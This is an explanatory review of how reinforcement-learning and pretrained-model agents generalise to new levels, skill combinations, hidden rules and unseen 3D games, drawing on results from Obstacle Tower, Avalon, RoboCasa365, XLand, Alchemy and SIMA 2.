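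## What happens when a level needs a new skill or a new combination of known skills?

*Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) is a 3D platform game in which an agent climbs a tower floor by floor. Higher floors have more complicated layouts, and some also introduce new mechanisms, such as the locked doors that first appear on floor 5. Agents trained on a hundred different towers never learned to get past these doors.

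### One tower or a hundred

The agent starts on floor 0 and has to find each floor's exit before time runs out. Clearing a floor or collecting an orb adds time, while falling into a pit or touching an enemy ends the episode. The agent receives an image of the scene, the time left and the number of keys it holds. It earns a reward of 1 for each floor, plus 0.1 for picking up a key, opening a door or solving a puzzle.

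For each floor, the generator plans a sequence of steps, such as finding a key, solving a puzzle, unlocking a door and reaching the stairs. The plans get longer on higher floors. The generator then arranges rooms on a grid to fit the plan and fills each room from a template. Every floor of every tower has its own layout, so an agent can't reuse one route.

Juliani and colleagues proposed two tests of generalisation. In the "weak" test, agents train on 100 seeds and then play towers generated from five others. The "strong" test also changes the visual theme, which determines the textures, object shapes and lighting. The strong test adds no new rules, so it covers only the mildest kind of novelty, a change of appearance.

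The researchers trained agents for 20 million steps with PPO and with Rainbow, an algorithm that learns from a store of past experience. Some agents trained on a single fixed tower and others on all 100. Fifteen Unity employees also played, with their first five minutes counting as training. The table shows the average number of floors cleared:

| Player | Fixed tower | New towers ("weak") | New towers, new theme ("strong") |
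|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained on the fixed tower | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| PPO, trained on 100 towers | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Rainbow, trained on the fixed tower | 7.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Rainbow, trained on 100 towers | 4.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| People | 15.2 | 15.6 | 9.3 |

The Rainbow agent trained on one tower cleared seven floors of that tower but only one floor of new towers, so most of what it had learned was specific to the training tower. Training on 100 towers lowered the score on that tower but raised it considerably on new ones. With a new theme, every agent averaged less than one floor. People also did worse with the new theme but still cleared about nine floors.

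### Why floor 5?

An agent that clears floors 0 to 4 and then gets stuck scores 5. Juliani and colleagues suggest that agents trained on varied towers couldn't deal with locked doors because, without long-term memory, they couldn't remember which doors they had found locked. The Rainbow agent trained on the fixed tower could get further by memorising the route to the key and back to the door.

Other results in the table suggest that the agents had problems besides memory. PPO scored exactly 5.0 on every attempt at the fixed tower, although it could have passed the door there by repeating a fixed route. It probably came across the key and the door too rarely in training to learn the sequence. Rainbow averaged 3.4 on new towers, so it often failed before it reached a locked door.

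*PPO Dash* (Booth, 2019) tested the memory explanation more directly, though without a controlled experiment. A modified PPO agent cleared 10 floors on towers kept out of training. An earlier version without recurrent memory cleared 9.2, so an agent can pass locked doors without it. This makes sense because an agent that picks up every key it sees and tries every door has little to remember, and the game displays how many keys it has.

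Booth had also cut the agent's choice of actions from 54 to 8, raised the reward for keys and doors tenfold, and trained for 200 million steps. In short runs of 10 million steps, the smaller set of actions raised the average from 1.21 floors to 4.49, while adding memory made no difference. But none of these runs reached an average of five floors, so they provide little evidence about what helps with locked doors.

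A second agent without memory also got past floor 5, after a long period with no progress. *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* (2020) reports that this agent reached about floor 6 on new towers and often found keys by chance. It reached only about floor 1 with unseen visual themes. The results from both agents suggest that the original agents had too little practice with keys. The training towers had locked doors, but the agents had to clear five floors each time before they could try one.

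### What the contest winners did

Unity then ran a public contest that received nearly 3,000 submissions. According to Unity's *Announcing Obstacle Tower Challenge Winners and Open Source Release*, the top three entries averaged 19.4, 16 and 13.2 floors on five unseen towers.

Alex Nichol, who won, first trained a network to recognise objects such as boxes and doors, and used its output to give the agent a record of what the agent had seen in the last 50 steps. The agent learned to imitate recordings of human play, and was then trained with a version of PPO that penalised it for straying far from the imitated behaviour. The runner-up, a team from Compscience.org, used PPO with fewer actions and a modified reward. They trained for 10 billion steps, 500 times as many as Juliani and colleagues, and concentrated training on the floors with keys where the agent's performance was middling. Songbin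 Choi, in third place, gave the agent a recurrent memory and repeatedly added human play to its training data.

The next three entries averaged 10.8, 10 and 10 floors. They got stuck at the next new mechanism, a puzzle on floor 10 where the agent must push a block onto a target. One of these teams trained separate networks for floors 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, but its networks for higher floors never learned to solve the puzzle.

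The contest shows that an agent can apply a skill to new layouts once it has really learned it, but not that an agent can use an unseen mechanism. The winners' agents had encountered keys and blocks in training, often with human demonstrations to copy, and were tested on new layouts made by the same rules. Unity left out the strong test because its own agents had failed it so badly.

It is less clear how the winner compares with people. Unity described 19.4 floors as similar to the performance of experienced human players, while the paper on its research platform, *Unity* (2018), puts the result above novices but well below experts. Choi thought a person could reach about floor 30. The human average of 15 comes from an earlier version of the game, which had fewer kinds of puzzle and enemy, and 25 floors instead of 100.

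A year later, *Integrating Distributed Architectures in Highly Modular RL Libraries* (2020) reported an average of 23.6 floors on five unseen towers. This figure is slightly inflated because it is the best result among many networks saved during training, chosen by their scores on those same towers. According to PyTorchRL's documentation, *Unity 3D Obstacle Tower Environment*, each training episode started on a random floor, up to the highest one reached in the previous episode, so that the agent got enough practice on the upper floors. The agent also earned an extra reward of 1 for picking up a key and 1.5 for putting a box in its place.

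### Chains of obstacles in Avalon

Obstacle Tower has no separate test of new combinations. Avalon, the island benchmark from 2022, does. Each of its 16 basic tasks has one piece of food and at most one obstacle. Four compositional tasks put several together:

- "Navigate" places a series of basic obstacles between the agent and a fruit.
- "Find" does the same, but the fruit may be out of sight at the start.
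- "Gather" has several fruits to collect.
- "Survive" has fruit and prey, and can include elements of every other task.

The generators can build levels that combine skills by putting one obstacle inside another. For example, a ring of cliffs may surround the food and a chasm may surround the cliffs, so the agent has to jump and then climb.

Albrecht and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms on different sets of tasks, using a curriculum in every run below. The scores are human-normalised.

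| Algorithm | Steps | Trained on | Basic tasks | Compositional tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50 million | 16 basic | 0.202 | 0.017 |
| DreamerV2 | 50 million | 16 basic | 0.244 | 0.016 |
| IMPALA | 50 million | 16 basic | 0.247 | 0.027 |
| IMPALA | 500 million | 16 basic | 0.274 | 0.042 |
| IMPALA | 50 million | all 20 | 0.188 | 0.016 |
| IMPALA | 50 million | 4 compositional | 0.021 | 0.002 |

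The agents trained only on single obstacles scored about a tenth as much on the compositional tasks as on the basic ones. Training IMPALA for ten times as long barely changed this. Most of the agents' compositional score came from "survive", where food is often plentiful and an agent can get some without dealing with a series of obstacles. PPO and DreamerV2 scored zero on "navigate".

Novelty was probably not the main reason the agents scored poorly on combinations of skills, because practising the combinations didn't help. The agent that trained on all 20 tasks had practised them and scored 0.016, compared with 0.027 for the agent that hadn't. This difference is small relative to the uncertainty, so the extra training may not have done any harm.

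Albrecht and colleagues suspect that the compositional tasks were too hard for the agents to learn from. An agent that crosses the chasm but fails at the cliff gets no food, so it learns nothing useful about the chasm. The curriculum would also have kept an agent that rarely succeeded at "navigate" on that task's easiest levels. Practice on the compositional tasks also took some of the same 50 million steps, leaving fewer for basic skills.

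Weak basic skills may explain much of the low score even without any special difficulty in combining them. IMPALA scored 0.309 on "jump", 0.229 on "climb" and 0.076 on "bridge", and in such tasks the score is close to the share of levels in which the agent gets the food. If success at each obstacle were independent of the others, the agent would get past a chasm and a cliff about 7% of the time:

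$$0.309 \times 0.229 \approx 0.071$$

With a bridge as well, it would succeed about 0.5% of the time. Its actual score on "navigate" was 0.012.

This calculation is rough and may be too pessimistic. Suppose the agent can pass every easy obstacle and no hard ones, and the obstacles within each level are equally difficult. It would then pass every obstacle in the easy levels, and its success rate would be far higher than the product. In that case, an actual score near the product would suggest that the agent has trouble combining skills. An experimenter could test this by recording how often the agent passes each obstacle in a series and comparing that with its success at the same obstacle on its own.

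### New skills in Avalon

Albrecht and colleagues also trained a separate agent on each basic task, again for 50 million steps. Nine of the 16 agents scored zero on their own task. An agent trained on all the basic tasks together scored above zero on eight of those nine tasks, including 0.229 on "climb" and 0.603 on "avoid", but not on "throw". Basic tasks share many elements, so an agent that has learned to walk to food and eat it on easy tasks is more likely to earn a reward when there is a cliff in the way.

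Knowing some skills therefore helped the agents learn others in training, but not always. On "hunt", the specialist scored 0.250, while the agent trained on all the basic tasks scored 0.071.

Zero-shot transfer to a different skill was much weaker. Albrecht and colleagues tested the specialists on tasks outside their training. Many could eat and move but made little progress on anything else. Nearly every Avalon task involves eating and moving, so these were hardly new skills.

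Albrecht and colleagues later reported on their website that well-tuned PPO agents did reasonably well on the more basic tasks, but that most reinforcement learning algorithms still struggled with the compositional ones. This led them to work on agents that reason more explicitly and to move from 3D worlds to text-based environments such as code editors and browsers.

### Separating new combinations from long tasks

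Avalon's compositional tasks are both new and longer than the basic ones, so a low score could come from the novelty or the length. *MAGMA-Bench* (October 2026) avoids part of this problem because its familiar tasks are already long. A language model directs one to three robots in a 3D simulator through jobs such as sorting laundry or making coffee, which take 10 to 90 actions. The model issues commands such as "take", "put" and "clean", and a motion planner carries them out.

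The benchmark's developers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 261,646 decisions from 11 families of tasks, then tested it on three kinds of task. Familiar tasks had new objects and goals but a known structure. New combinations mixed elements that the model had not seen together in that family, such as an object-assignment rule that had appeared only in another family. The third kind came from Packaging, a twelfth family absent from training. The episode counts below are derived from the published success rates and intervals.

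| Test | Tasks | Episodes | Success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 74 | 906 | 38.2% | 35.1% to 41.4% |
| New combinations | 15 | 198 | 33.3% | 27.1% to 40.2% |
| Held-out family | 10 | 150 | 24.0% | 17.9% to 31.4% |

The success rate is 5 percentage points lower for new combinations than for familiar tasks, and 14 points lower for the new family. These are relative drops of 13% and 37%. The first drop could be due to chance, but the second is probably real. The intervals treat all episodes as independent, even though each task appears in several variants, with the instructions worded in three ways. The two harder tests have only 15 and 10 distinct tasks, so the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals indicate.

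Packaging also has more very long missions than the other families, which makes it harder. The model succeeded on 73% of the shortest missions and 22% of the longest. But the mix of mission lengths alone would lead to about 33% success in Packaging and 36% elsewhere, so length explains only a few points of the drop.

The number of robots probably matters more, and it works in the opposite direction. In episodes without disruptions such as failed grasps or changed instructions, the model succeeded on 67.6% of single-robot tasks but only 11.4% of tasks with several robots. About two fifths of the familiar tasks need several robots, compared with about a quarter of the new combinations and none of the Packaging tasks. If the model succeeded on roughly 11% of multi-robot episodes in all three groups, its single-robot success rate would be a little over 55% on familiar tasks, about 41% on new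 combinations and 24% on Packaging. The raw figures may therefore understate the drop in success due to novelty by more than half. A breakdown of each test by number of robots would test this estimate.

Even so, the model learned something general. It succeeded on 24% of missions in packaging, a family it had never seen, compared with at most about 2% of missions of any length before fine-tuning. Some of this improvement may come from learning to issue commands in the correct format, which the developers didn't measure separately. Packaging is a new kind of job, but it uses the same kinds of objects, commands and basic robot actions as the training families.

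### Combining skills when the agent has to move

*RoboCasa365* (2026) requires an agent to interpret images and control a robot's arm, neither of which MAGMA-Bench does. Its tasks take place in simulated kitchens: 65 need a single skill, such as opening a drawer, and 300 need a sequence of skills. The *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes the standard test, which has 18 single-skill tasks, 16 sequences that appear in the training demonstrations and 16 that don't. The two groups of sequences are of similar length, so comparing them shows how much novelty lowers performance, while comparing single-skill tasks with familiar sequences mostly shows the effect of longer tasks.

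The table gives success rates from three papers. *Axiom-0* (2026) reports its own system's results and a leaderboard from October 3, 2026, which includes Paimon-0 and ABot-M0.6. The RLDX-1 figures come from *SEES* (2026). The last system, from *OpenRUA* (2026), controls the robot without a policy learned from robot data.

| System | Single skills | Familiar sequences | New sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
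| Axiom-0 | 86.2% | 60.1% | 37.6% |
| Paimon-0 | 79.3% | 55.8% | 36.7% |
| ABot-M0.6 | 79.4% | 48.3% | 7.9% |
| RLDX-1 | 66.4% | 20.4% | 6.0% |
| OpenRUA | 61.1% | 26.3% | 28.1% |

OpenRUA is a useful control because it hasn't trained on either group of sequences. It does about equally well on both, which suggests that the new ones aren't harder in themselves. The other systems therefore do worse on new sequences than on familiar ones mostly because they fail to generalise. OpenRUA's own drop, from 61.1% to under 30%, comes from having to carry out several steps.

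Paimon-0 and ABot-M0.6 are equally good at single skills and fairly close on familiar sequences, but Paimon-0 succeeds on new sequences more than four times as often as ABot-M0.6. An agent's success at individual skills therefore does not reliably predict how well it can combine them.

*OpenRUA* cites a robot policy whose success on the new sequences rose from 0.2% to 42.1% after training on demonstrations of them. In Avalon, by contrast, training on the compositional tasks didn't help. The results probably differ because a demonstration shows the agent every step, whereas an Avalon agent had to complete a whole series of obstacles by trial and error before it got any reward.

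The highest reported score on the new sequences is 71.3%, in *EmbodiedRSI* (2026). The system in that paper is designed to keep learning, so its score may partly reflect adaptation and isn't directly comparable with a zero-shot result. Scores also vary with the set-up. The Harness VLA system scores 40.1% on the new sequences in *EmbodiedRSI*, but 13.8% or 15.0% in the figures that *OpenRUA* cites, depending on which coding agent it uses.

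Results from real robots also suggest that combining skills is difficult in itself. In *ATOM-Bench* (2026), the pretrained robot policy Pi0.5 scored 83.3% on single skills but completed only 15.8% of unseen combinations. If each step had an independent 83.3% chance of success, the policy would still complete five steps in a row 40% of the time, and its completion rate would fall to 16% only at about ten steps.

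One possible cause is the transition between skills. A robot that has practised picking up a cup from a neutral position may fail if it has just closed a drawer and its arm is still near the handle. RoboCombine, a benchmark from *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (2026), tests such transitions. Agents train only on single skills, then have to perform two of them in a given order. Besides overall success, the benchmark measures how often an agent that has completed the first skill goes on to complete the second:

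$$\text{conversion} = \frac{\text{episodes with both skills completed in order}}{\text{episodes with the first skill completed}}$$

Suppose an agent succeeds at the second skill 80% of the time when it starts from the usual position. A conversion rate near 80% would mean that the transition doesn't reduce its success, while a rate of 30% would mean that the agent has the skill but often can't use it from the position where the first skill ends. An experimenter could calculate the same rate in Avalon for a chasm followed by a cliff.

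## Can an agent work out unseen rules while it acts?

Training in Avalon or Obstacle Tower does little to teach an agent to discover unfamiliar rules by experiment, because the same rules hold in every level. DeepMind built XLand, a series of 3D worlds in which first the goals and later the rules changed from level to level. These changes gave agents a reason to learn to experiment.

### New goals, same physics

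Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) introduced the first version of XLand in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. Each task combines a generated world with a generated game. The world has floors at different heights, joined by ramps, and movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. The game gives each of up to three players a goal built from four relations: being near something, seeing it, holding it, and being on a floor of a particular colour. Goals can join these relations with "and", "or" and "not". For example, a player might have to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. An episode lasts two minutes, or 900 time steps, and a player earns 1 point for every step at which its goal is met.

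To keep the test games out of training, the generator rejected any training game that matched one of them, even if the match appeared only after swapping colours. It did the same for worlds. The test set contained 1,678 pairs of games and worlds, and the agent played each pair with seven different co-players. However, the test games used the same relations as the training games, and objects behaved the same way throughout. The test games therefore combined familiar parts in new ways and contained no new mechanisms.

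The reward a player can earn varies greatly from game to game. Stooke and colleagues therefore divided the agent's score in each game by an estimate of the best achievable score, which they took from the strongest mixture of agents they had trained. They then sorted the results and reported percentiles, from the lowest score up to the median. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 in every game, while another scores 1 in 60% of the games and 0 in the rest. Both average 0.6, but their percentiles differ:

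| | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 in every game | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 in 60% of games, 0 in the rest | 0 | 1 |

One agent counts as better than another only if it does at least as well at every percentile and better at one or more. By this standard, neither of these two agents is better than the other.

Training ran in five rounds, each producing a new set of agents that began by imitating the best agent of the round before. The first two rounds mainly encouraged agents to earn at least some reward in as many games as possible. These are the test results:

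| | Games with any reward | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent after two rounds | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| Final agent | 95% | 82% | 112% |

The median of 112% is relative to other agents, so it doesn't mean that the final agent was better than people. "Any reward" is also an easy standard to meet, since one rewarded step out of 900 is enough. Stooke and colleagues examined the games in which no agent earned any reward and concluded that people couldn't solve them either. Nearly all required the player to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a certain floor, and in one game, a physics bug had put the object out of reach.

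### The games that defeated the agent

The researchers also wrote 42 games by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. Many contained situations that the generator could produce only rarely or not at all. The final agent earned some reward in 36 of them, one of which only required it to stay where it started. It earned nothing in the other six:

| Game | What the agent has to do |
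|---|---|
| Make Follow (easy and hard versions) | lead a player who follows it to a particular floor |
| Sheep Herder | make another player stand near certain objects |
| Find Cube With Teaser | reach a cube that it can see but can't walk straight to |
| Tool Use Climb | use objects to reach a higher floor |
| Tool Use Gap (wide version) | reach an object on the far side of a wide gap |

The last game resembles the chasm levels described earlier. The agent earned reward when the gap was narrower, but it fell into the wider one and couldn't get out. The training worlds had no inescapable pits, so the agent had never had to avoid one. The wider gap was harder, and it also broke a regularity that the agent's behaviour relied on.

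In other games the agent did find solutions by trial and error. One required it to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one, but not near each other, which works if the three stand in a row with the purple cube in the middle. The agent repeatedly pushed the cubes together, looked at them and rearranged them. After about 50 seconds it reached a correct arrangement by chance and stopped. Its inputs didn't include the reward, so it had to recognise from the image that it had succeeded.

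In another example, the agent had to reach an upper floor that had no ramp. It threw objects until a slab landed against that floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may simply throw things when it has no better option. Such successes may also be rare, because the agent never earned any reward in Tool Use Climb, which requires much the same thing.

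Neither example involved a new rule. The agent knew its goal and the objects behaved as they had in training, so it only had to discover where to put them.

Brief further training helped a lot. Stooke and colleagues trained the agent for another 100 million steps on each of several hand-written games and compared it with an untrained network given the same practice. The scores are averages, as a share of the 900 points that would be the most anyone could earn:

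| Agent | Share of 900 points |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on the game | 9% |
| XLand agent, zero-shot | 39% |
| XLand agent after further training | 77% |

After 100 million steps of training, the agent went from earning no reward to earning it consistently on the easy version of Make Follow. The training took only 30 minutes of computing time, but it covered about 111,000 episodes, or five months of continuous play. The result shows that the agent's skills were a good starting point for learning a new game, but not that it could learn one in a few attempts.

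Two other things limit what we can learn from the first XLand. The agent received its goal as a table of numbers that specified the relations, so it never had to interpret an instruction or work out what earned reward. DeepMind also did not release the environment, so outside researchers couldn't test their own agents in it or write new games for DeepMind's agents.

### Rules the agent can't see

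Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), also at DeepMind, varied the rules themselves in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. Their XLand 2.0 has "production rules", which turn objects into other objects. For instance, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The agent may see a rule in full, see it with one part masked, or know only that some rule exists.

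The generator makes a game by picking a goal and adding a chain of rules that the player must trigger in order. It then adds up to ten irrelevant objects, along with dead-end rules that can use up something the player needs. An agent that triggers every rule it can will often make the game unsolvable.

| | XLand (2021) | XLand 2.0 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | given as numbers | given as numbers |
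| Rules | the same in every game | different in each game, often hidden |
| Does the agent observe its reward? | no | yes |
| Length of one attempt | 2 minutes | 10 to 40 seconds |
| Attempts at each task | 1 | 1 to 6 in training, usually up to 13 in tests |

Bauer and colleagues call each attempt a trial. After a trial, the world resets, but the agent, AdA, keeps its memory. Training rewards AdA across all the trials, so it benefits from remembering what it learned in earlier ones. This approach is called meta-reinforcement learning because the agent learns how to learn. AdA's network doesn't change during a test, whereas SIMA 2, a later DeepMind agent, can improve by training on its own play.

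The test set contained 1,000 generated tasks, with games and landscapes that did not appear in training. The researchers also wrote 30 single-player tasks by hand. But the hidden rules in the generated tasks came from the same generator as the training rules and used the same shapes, colours and relations. AdA had therefore already learned from billions of steps what kinds of rule to expect, and had to work out which rule applied in each game.

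### One task, trial by trial

In the hand-written task Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent has to hold a black cube, but the world contains none at the start. One rule creates a black cube when the agent brings the right objects together, and a second rule destroys objects it needs to make the cube. Both rules are hidden, and the landscape has drops that the agent can't climb back up.

In the first trial, the agent tries out combinations of objects. If it finds the right pair, the black cube appears and the agent can pick it up. If it triggers the wrong rule, the objects are gone and it can no longer succeed in that trial. The world then resets, and in the second trial the agent may still be trying combinations of the same objects. Once it has found the solution, it uses later trials to collect the right objects more efficiently. With eight trials, its score on the last one is close to that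 of a version of AdA that had trained further on the hand-written tasks.

The score rises because the agent solves the task more often and because it solves it sooner, which leaves more time to earn reward for holding the cube. A rising score therefore does not by itself measure how well the agent has worked out the rules.

Bauer and colleagues describe this behaviour as "hypothesis-driven exploration", though simply repeating whatever worked and changing whatever didn't could produce much the same pattern. One result suggests that AdA does more than react to its last attempt. Among agents trained on up to 24 trials, those whose memory covered more trials scored higher in later ones.

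Another result suggests that AdA doesn't plan its experiments. It can see how many trials remain, so it could use the first of eight trials to explore but try to score well immediately when it has only one. Yet its first-trial scores were almost identical in the two cases. Bauer and colleagues suggest that exploring more may not have helped in these tasks, or that training discouraged it by rewarding the agent in every trial and giving more weight to early rewards.

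### More trials, larger networks and more games

Bauer and colleagues varied the number of trials AdA had at each task and scored only the last trial, as a fraction of the score that a version of AdA with extra training on the test tasks could reach. More trials improved AdA's score on over 80% of the generated tasks. The second trial brought the largest gain, but scores kept rising up to 13 trials, more than twice as many as AdA had ever had in training, and then stopped improving. Agents trained with up to 24 trials and a longer memory continued to adapt for over half an hour.

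AdA also did as well on a single trial as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt had not made it worse at zero-shot play.

Larger networks scored higher, and their advantage grew with the number of trials. The main part of the network ranged from 6 million to 265 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The gains were especially clear at the 20th percentile, the score that an agent reaches or exceeds on 80% of tasks. Every network in this comparison trained for the same number of steps, which required far more computation for the large ones. With equal computation, the best size was about 57 million parameters.

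To see whether more training tasks helped, the researchers compared two pools:

| Pool | Worlds | Games | Possible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4,000 | 50,000 | 200 million |
| Large | 50,000 | 500,000 | 25 billion |

Agents trained on the large pool did better on the test tasks, and the difference was greater for the larger of the two networks tested. Even the small pool had more tasks than the agents could have played. They trained for 25 billion steps and played each task for 30 episodes of at least 75 steps, so they met at most about 11 million tasks. But the small pool reuses the same games and worlds in many tasks, and each game could have come up about 200 times on average, compared with about 20 in the large pool. The benefit therefore probably came from a greater variety of games, worlds or both. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because the large pool had more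 of each.

A further comparison suggests that the landscapes matter. When all the training games took place in one empty room, networks above 42 million parameters did worse than smaller ones. With 4,000 landscapes, scores kept improving with network size up to at least 75 million parameters. This evidence is weaker because the agents in the two conditions began by imitating different teachers, and each was tested in the kind of world it had trained in.

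### How AdA compared with people

One hundred people played the 30 hand-written tasks after practising on 23 others. Each person played each task once, with one to eight trials. People and AdA both improved with more trials, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as people's in most tasks. The paper bases its claim of adaptation on a "human timescale" on this comparison.

Comparing overall performance is less reliable than comparing learning rates. The human players reported lag, and scores were relative to what an agent could earn. They also saw a much sharper image than the agent did and had unlimited time between trials to read the goal and any visible rules. The human timescale applies only to the test, not to AdA's training, which amounted to more than a century of play.

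The tasks that only one side could solve are more informative:

- **Spacer Tool:** Two objects have to end up close together, but lifting or touching either destroys it. People worked out that they could push one with a third object. AdA couldn't, and Bauer and colleagues note that using one object to move another is extremely rare in XLand.
- **Small Workstation, with all rules visible:** The player has to combine eight objects on a high plateau without knocking any off. AdA could do this but people couldn't, probably because it requires such precise control.

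Small Workstation contains no hidden rules, so it doesn't test whether an agent can discover them. Spacer Tool is the better test of an unseen mechanism, and AdA failed it even with repeated trials. Human demonstrations helped AdA on some tasks, but they couldn't make up for kinds of situation missing from its training. Its ability to experiment seems to have covered the kinds of interaction that were useful in its training games.

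### Why did agents fail in Alchemy?

Two years before AdA, DeepMind tried a similar idea with much less success. *Alchemy* (2021) describes a 3D game in which the player dips stones into potions to make them more valuable. The potions' effects follow a hidden "chemistry" that stays the same across the trials of one episode and changes in the next episode. A player who works out the chemistry early can use it for the rest of the episode.

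*Alchemy* tested two of the strongest reinforcement learning agents of the time and reported a "striking failure of structure learning". Bauer and colleagues, who took the idea for production rules from *Alchemy*, report that the agent with a small transformer did only marginally better than a random heuristic. *Alchemy* found that the agents had trouble identifying the hidden structure, which suggests that seeing and moving were not the main difficulty.

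AdA had advantages over these agents. It used a larger network and an automatic curriculum that picked tasks of suitable difficulty, and it began by imitating a smaller agent that had already trained. In the AdA experiments, an agent whose recurrent memory could not look back at particular past moments failed to adapt, and one that trained on randomly chosen tasks did much worse than one with a curriculum.

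The games also differ in what changes between trials. In XLand 2.0, every trial of a task starts with the same objects in the same places, and only the direction the agent faces varies. Once AdA has solved the task, it can do well by repeating its solution. Alchemy provides new stones and potions in each trial, so the player has to apply what it learned about the chemistry to objects in a different state. AdA's success is therefore weaker evidence that it learned a rule than success in Alchemy would be. Moving the objects between trials while keeping the rules would show whether AdA had learned more than a route.

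Since the two studies differ in their agents and their games, they can't show which difference mattered most. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) provides some evidence that a different agent can do better in Alchemy. Its agent learned a model of the game, used it to plan, and scored significantly higher than earlier agents. But it played a symbolic version without 3D images or movement.

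### Hidden rules outside 3D worlds

In both versions of XLand, the agent was given its goal. In the 2D puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules, and actions used to explore count towards the score. AdA's last-trial score leaves out exploration in earlier trials, so two agents could get the same score even if one had wasted far more attempts.

*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, from September 2026, tested whether practice at finding hidden information carries over to unfamiliar kinds of problem. Shen and colleagues worked with text, which makes it easier to generate varied problems with known answers. Their program creates and solves a mathematical problem, then a language model turns it into a scenario, such as running a warehouse, with tools for looking things up and making decisions. This process produced 3,300 environments for a few cents each.

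In the warehouse scenario, the agent orders stock for several products that share limited space. It can look up prices and a forecast, but the table of actual demand stays hidden. Every query uses one of a limited number of turns, and a lost sale can't be recovered. The score is scaled like a human-normalised one, except that 0 is the result of a simple default strategy and 1 is the best possible result for a player who knows everything. Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 1 count as 1. An agent that has to discover the hidden numbers may be unable to reach 1 even with perfect play.

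Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model from Alibaba, on three families of problems. Its average score rose from 0.204 to 0.815 on a test covering five families, at least two of which were absent from training. If each family counted equally, the model must have averaged at least 0.54 on the unfamiliar ones, because it could score no more than 1 on each of the others. In a wider test, it improved on all eight untrained families. Some of these were other optimisation problems, while others had a different structure of decisions or observations.

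The model had already done well when Shen and colleagues wrote out the same problems in full. Training could therefore mostly improve how it acted in a changing situation, including how it found missing information and decided when to commit, rather than how it solved the mathematics. The gains also extended to environments the program had not generated. In a 365-day simulation of an online shop, the trained model ended with 3.4 times as much money as the original and beat Qwen3.7-Max, another Alibaba model. On tests of calling software functions over several steps, it gained only 2.84 percentage points.

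These results go further than AdA's in one respect, because the unseen families differed from the training families in more than which rules were drawn. But the model may have learned a lot about warehouses and shops in pretraining. It could also request information by name, whereas an agent in a 3D world has to notice that an object might be useful, reach it and handle it correctly before it can learn anything about the rule.

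## Do agents built on pretrained models do better in unseen 3D worlds?

AdA learned only from XLand, whereas an agent built on a pretrained model also draws on its pretraining data, which can cover things like what a campfire looks like and that keys open doors. Such agents can now complete tasks, and sometimes whole storylines, in commercial 3D games that were left out of their gameplay training. It is less clear how much of this comes from generalising to new worlds and how much from text about the games in the pretraining data.

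### Turning a language model into a player

Pretraining alone does not produce a competent player. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) tested two of Google's Gemini models on tasks in ten 3D environments without training them on any gameplay. Even after considerable work on the prompts, the smaller model, Gemini Flash-Lite, succeeded 3.2% of the time, and the larger, Gemini Pro, succeeded 7.0% of the time.

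The SIMA Team, a group at Google DeepMind, then turned Flash-Lite into an agent called SIMA 2, mainly by training it on recordings of people playing. In some sessions, one person played freely and described the recording afterwards. In others, one person watched the screen and gave instructions while another carried them out. The researchers cut the recordings into short clips, each with one instruction, and trained the model to produce the player's inputs from the instruction and the images on the screen. SIMA 2 writes its actions as text, which a program converts into key presses, clicks and mouse movements.

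SIMA 2 learned to connect its actions to reasoning from a smaller set of examples. These were recordings of successful play to which Gemini Pro had added written thoughts and dialogue, and SIMA 2 learned to produce both. When a user tells it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it writes that this must be the red house down the street and then walks there. The last stage of training was reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program could check.

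Training on key presses can erase what a model learned earlier, which would defeat the purpose of starting with a pretrained one. The researchers therefore mixed ordinary Gemini training data into the gameplay data. After training, SIMA 2 kept most of its general abilities, though it scored lower than the original model, in relative terms, by 8.4% on a coding test, 15.4% on competition mathematics and 19.5% on difficult science questions.

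### Two games kept out of training

SIMA 2 trained in three research environments and seven commercial games, among them the survival game *Valheim* and the space game *No Man's Sky*. The SIMA Team measured its success in two games left out of training and tried it more informally in two other settings:

| Test | What was new | What was familiar |
|---|---|---|
| *ASKA*, a game about building a Viking village | the game, its menus and the management of villagers | gathering, crafting and fighting, as in other survival games |
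| 50 kinds of task in *Minecraft* | playing the game, and its blocky look | mining and crafting, plus whatever Gemini had read about Minecraft |
| *The Gunk*, a story-driven adventure | the game and a handheld suction tool | walking, and following prompts on the screen |
| Worlds generated by Genie 3, another Google DeepMind model | the scenes and their photographic look | walking to a named object |

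A new game is usually a harder test than new levels of a familiar one. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that a different game can change what the actions mean and the player's goal, as well as the visuals.

The previous agent, SIMA 1 (2024), could do little more in ASKA than open the map or pick up an object right beside it. In Minecraft it completed only two kinds of task, collecting dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2 had a success rate more than 10 percentage points higher in each game and completed tasks in 26 of the 50 Minecraft categories.

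The figure of 26 is hard to interpret, because a category seems to count even if the agent succeeded only once. Each category had 15 different starting worlds. If an agent had a 5% chance of success on every attempt, the expected number of categories with at least one success would be

$$50 \times (1 - 0.95^{15}) \approx 27$$

SIMA 2's overall success rate must have been above 10%. An agent that succeeded 10% of the time in every category would have had some success in about 40 of the 50, but SIMA 2 succeeded in only 26 and never in the other 24, so its skills were uneven. If all categories count equally, it averaged at least 19% in those 26.

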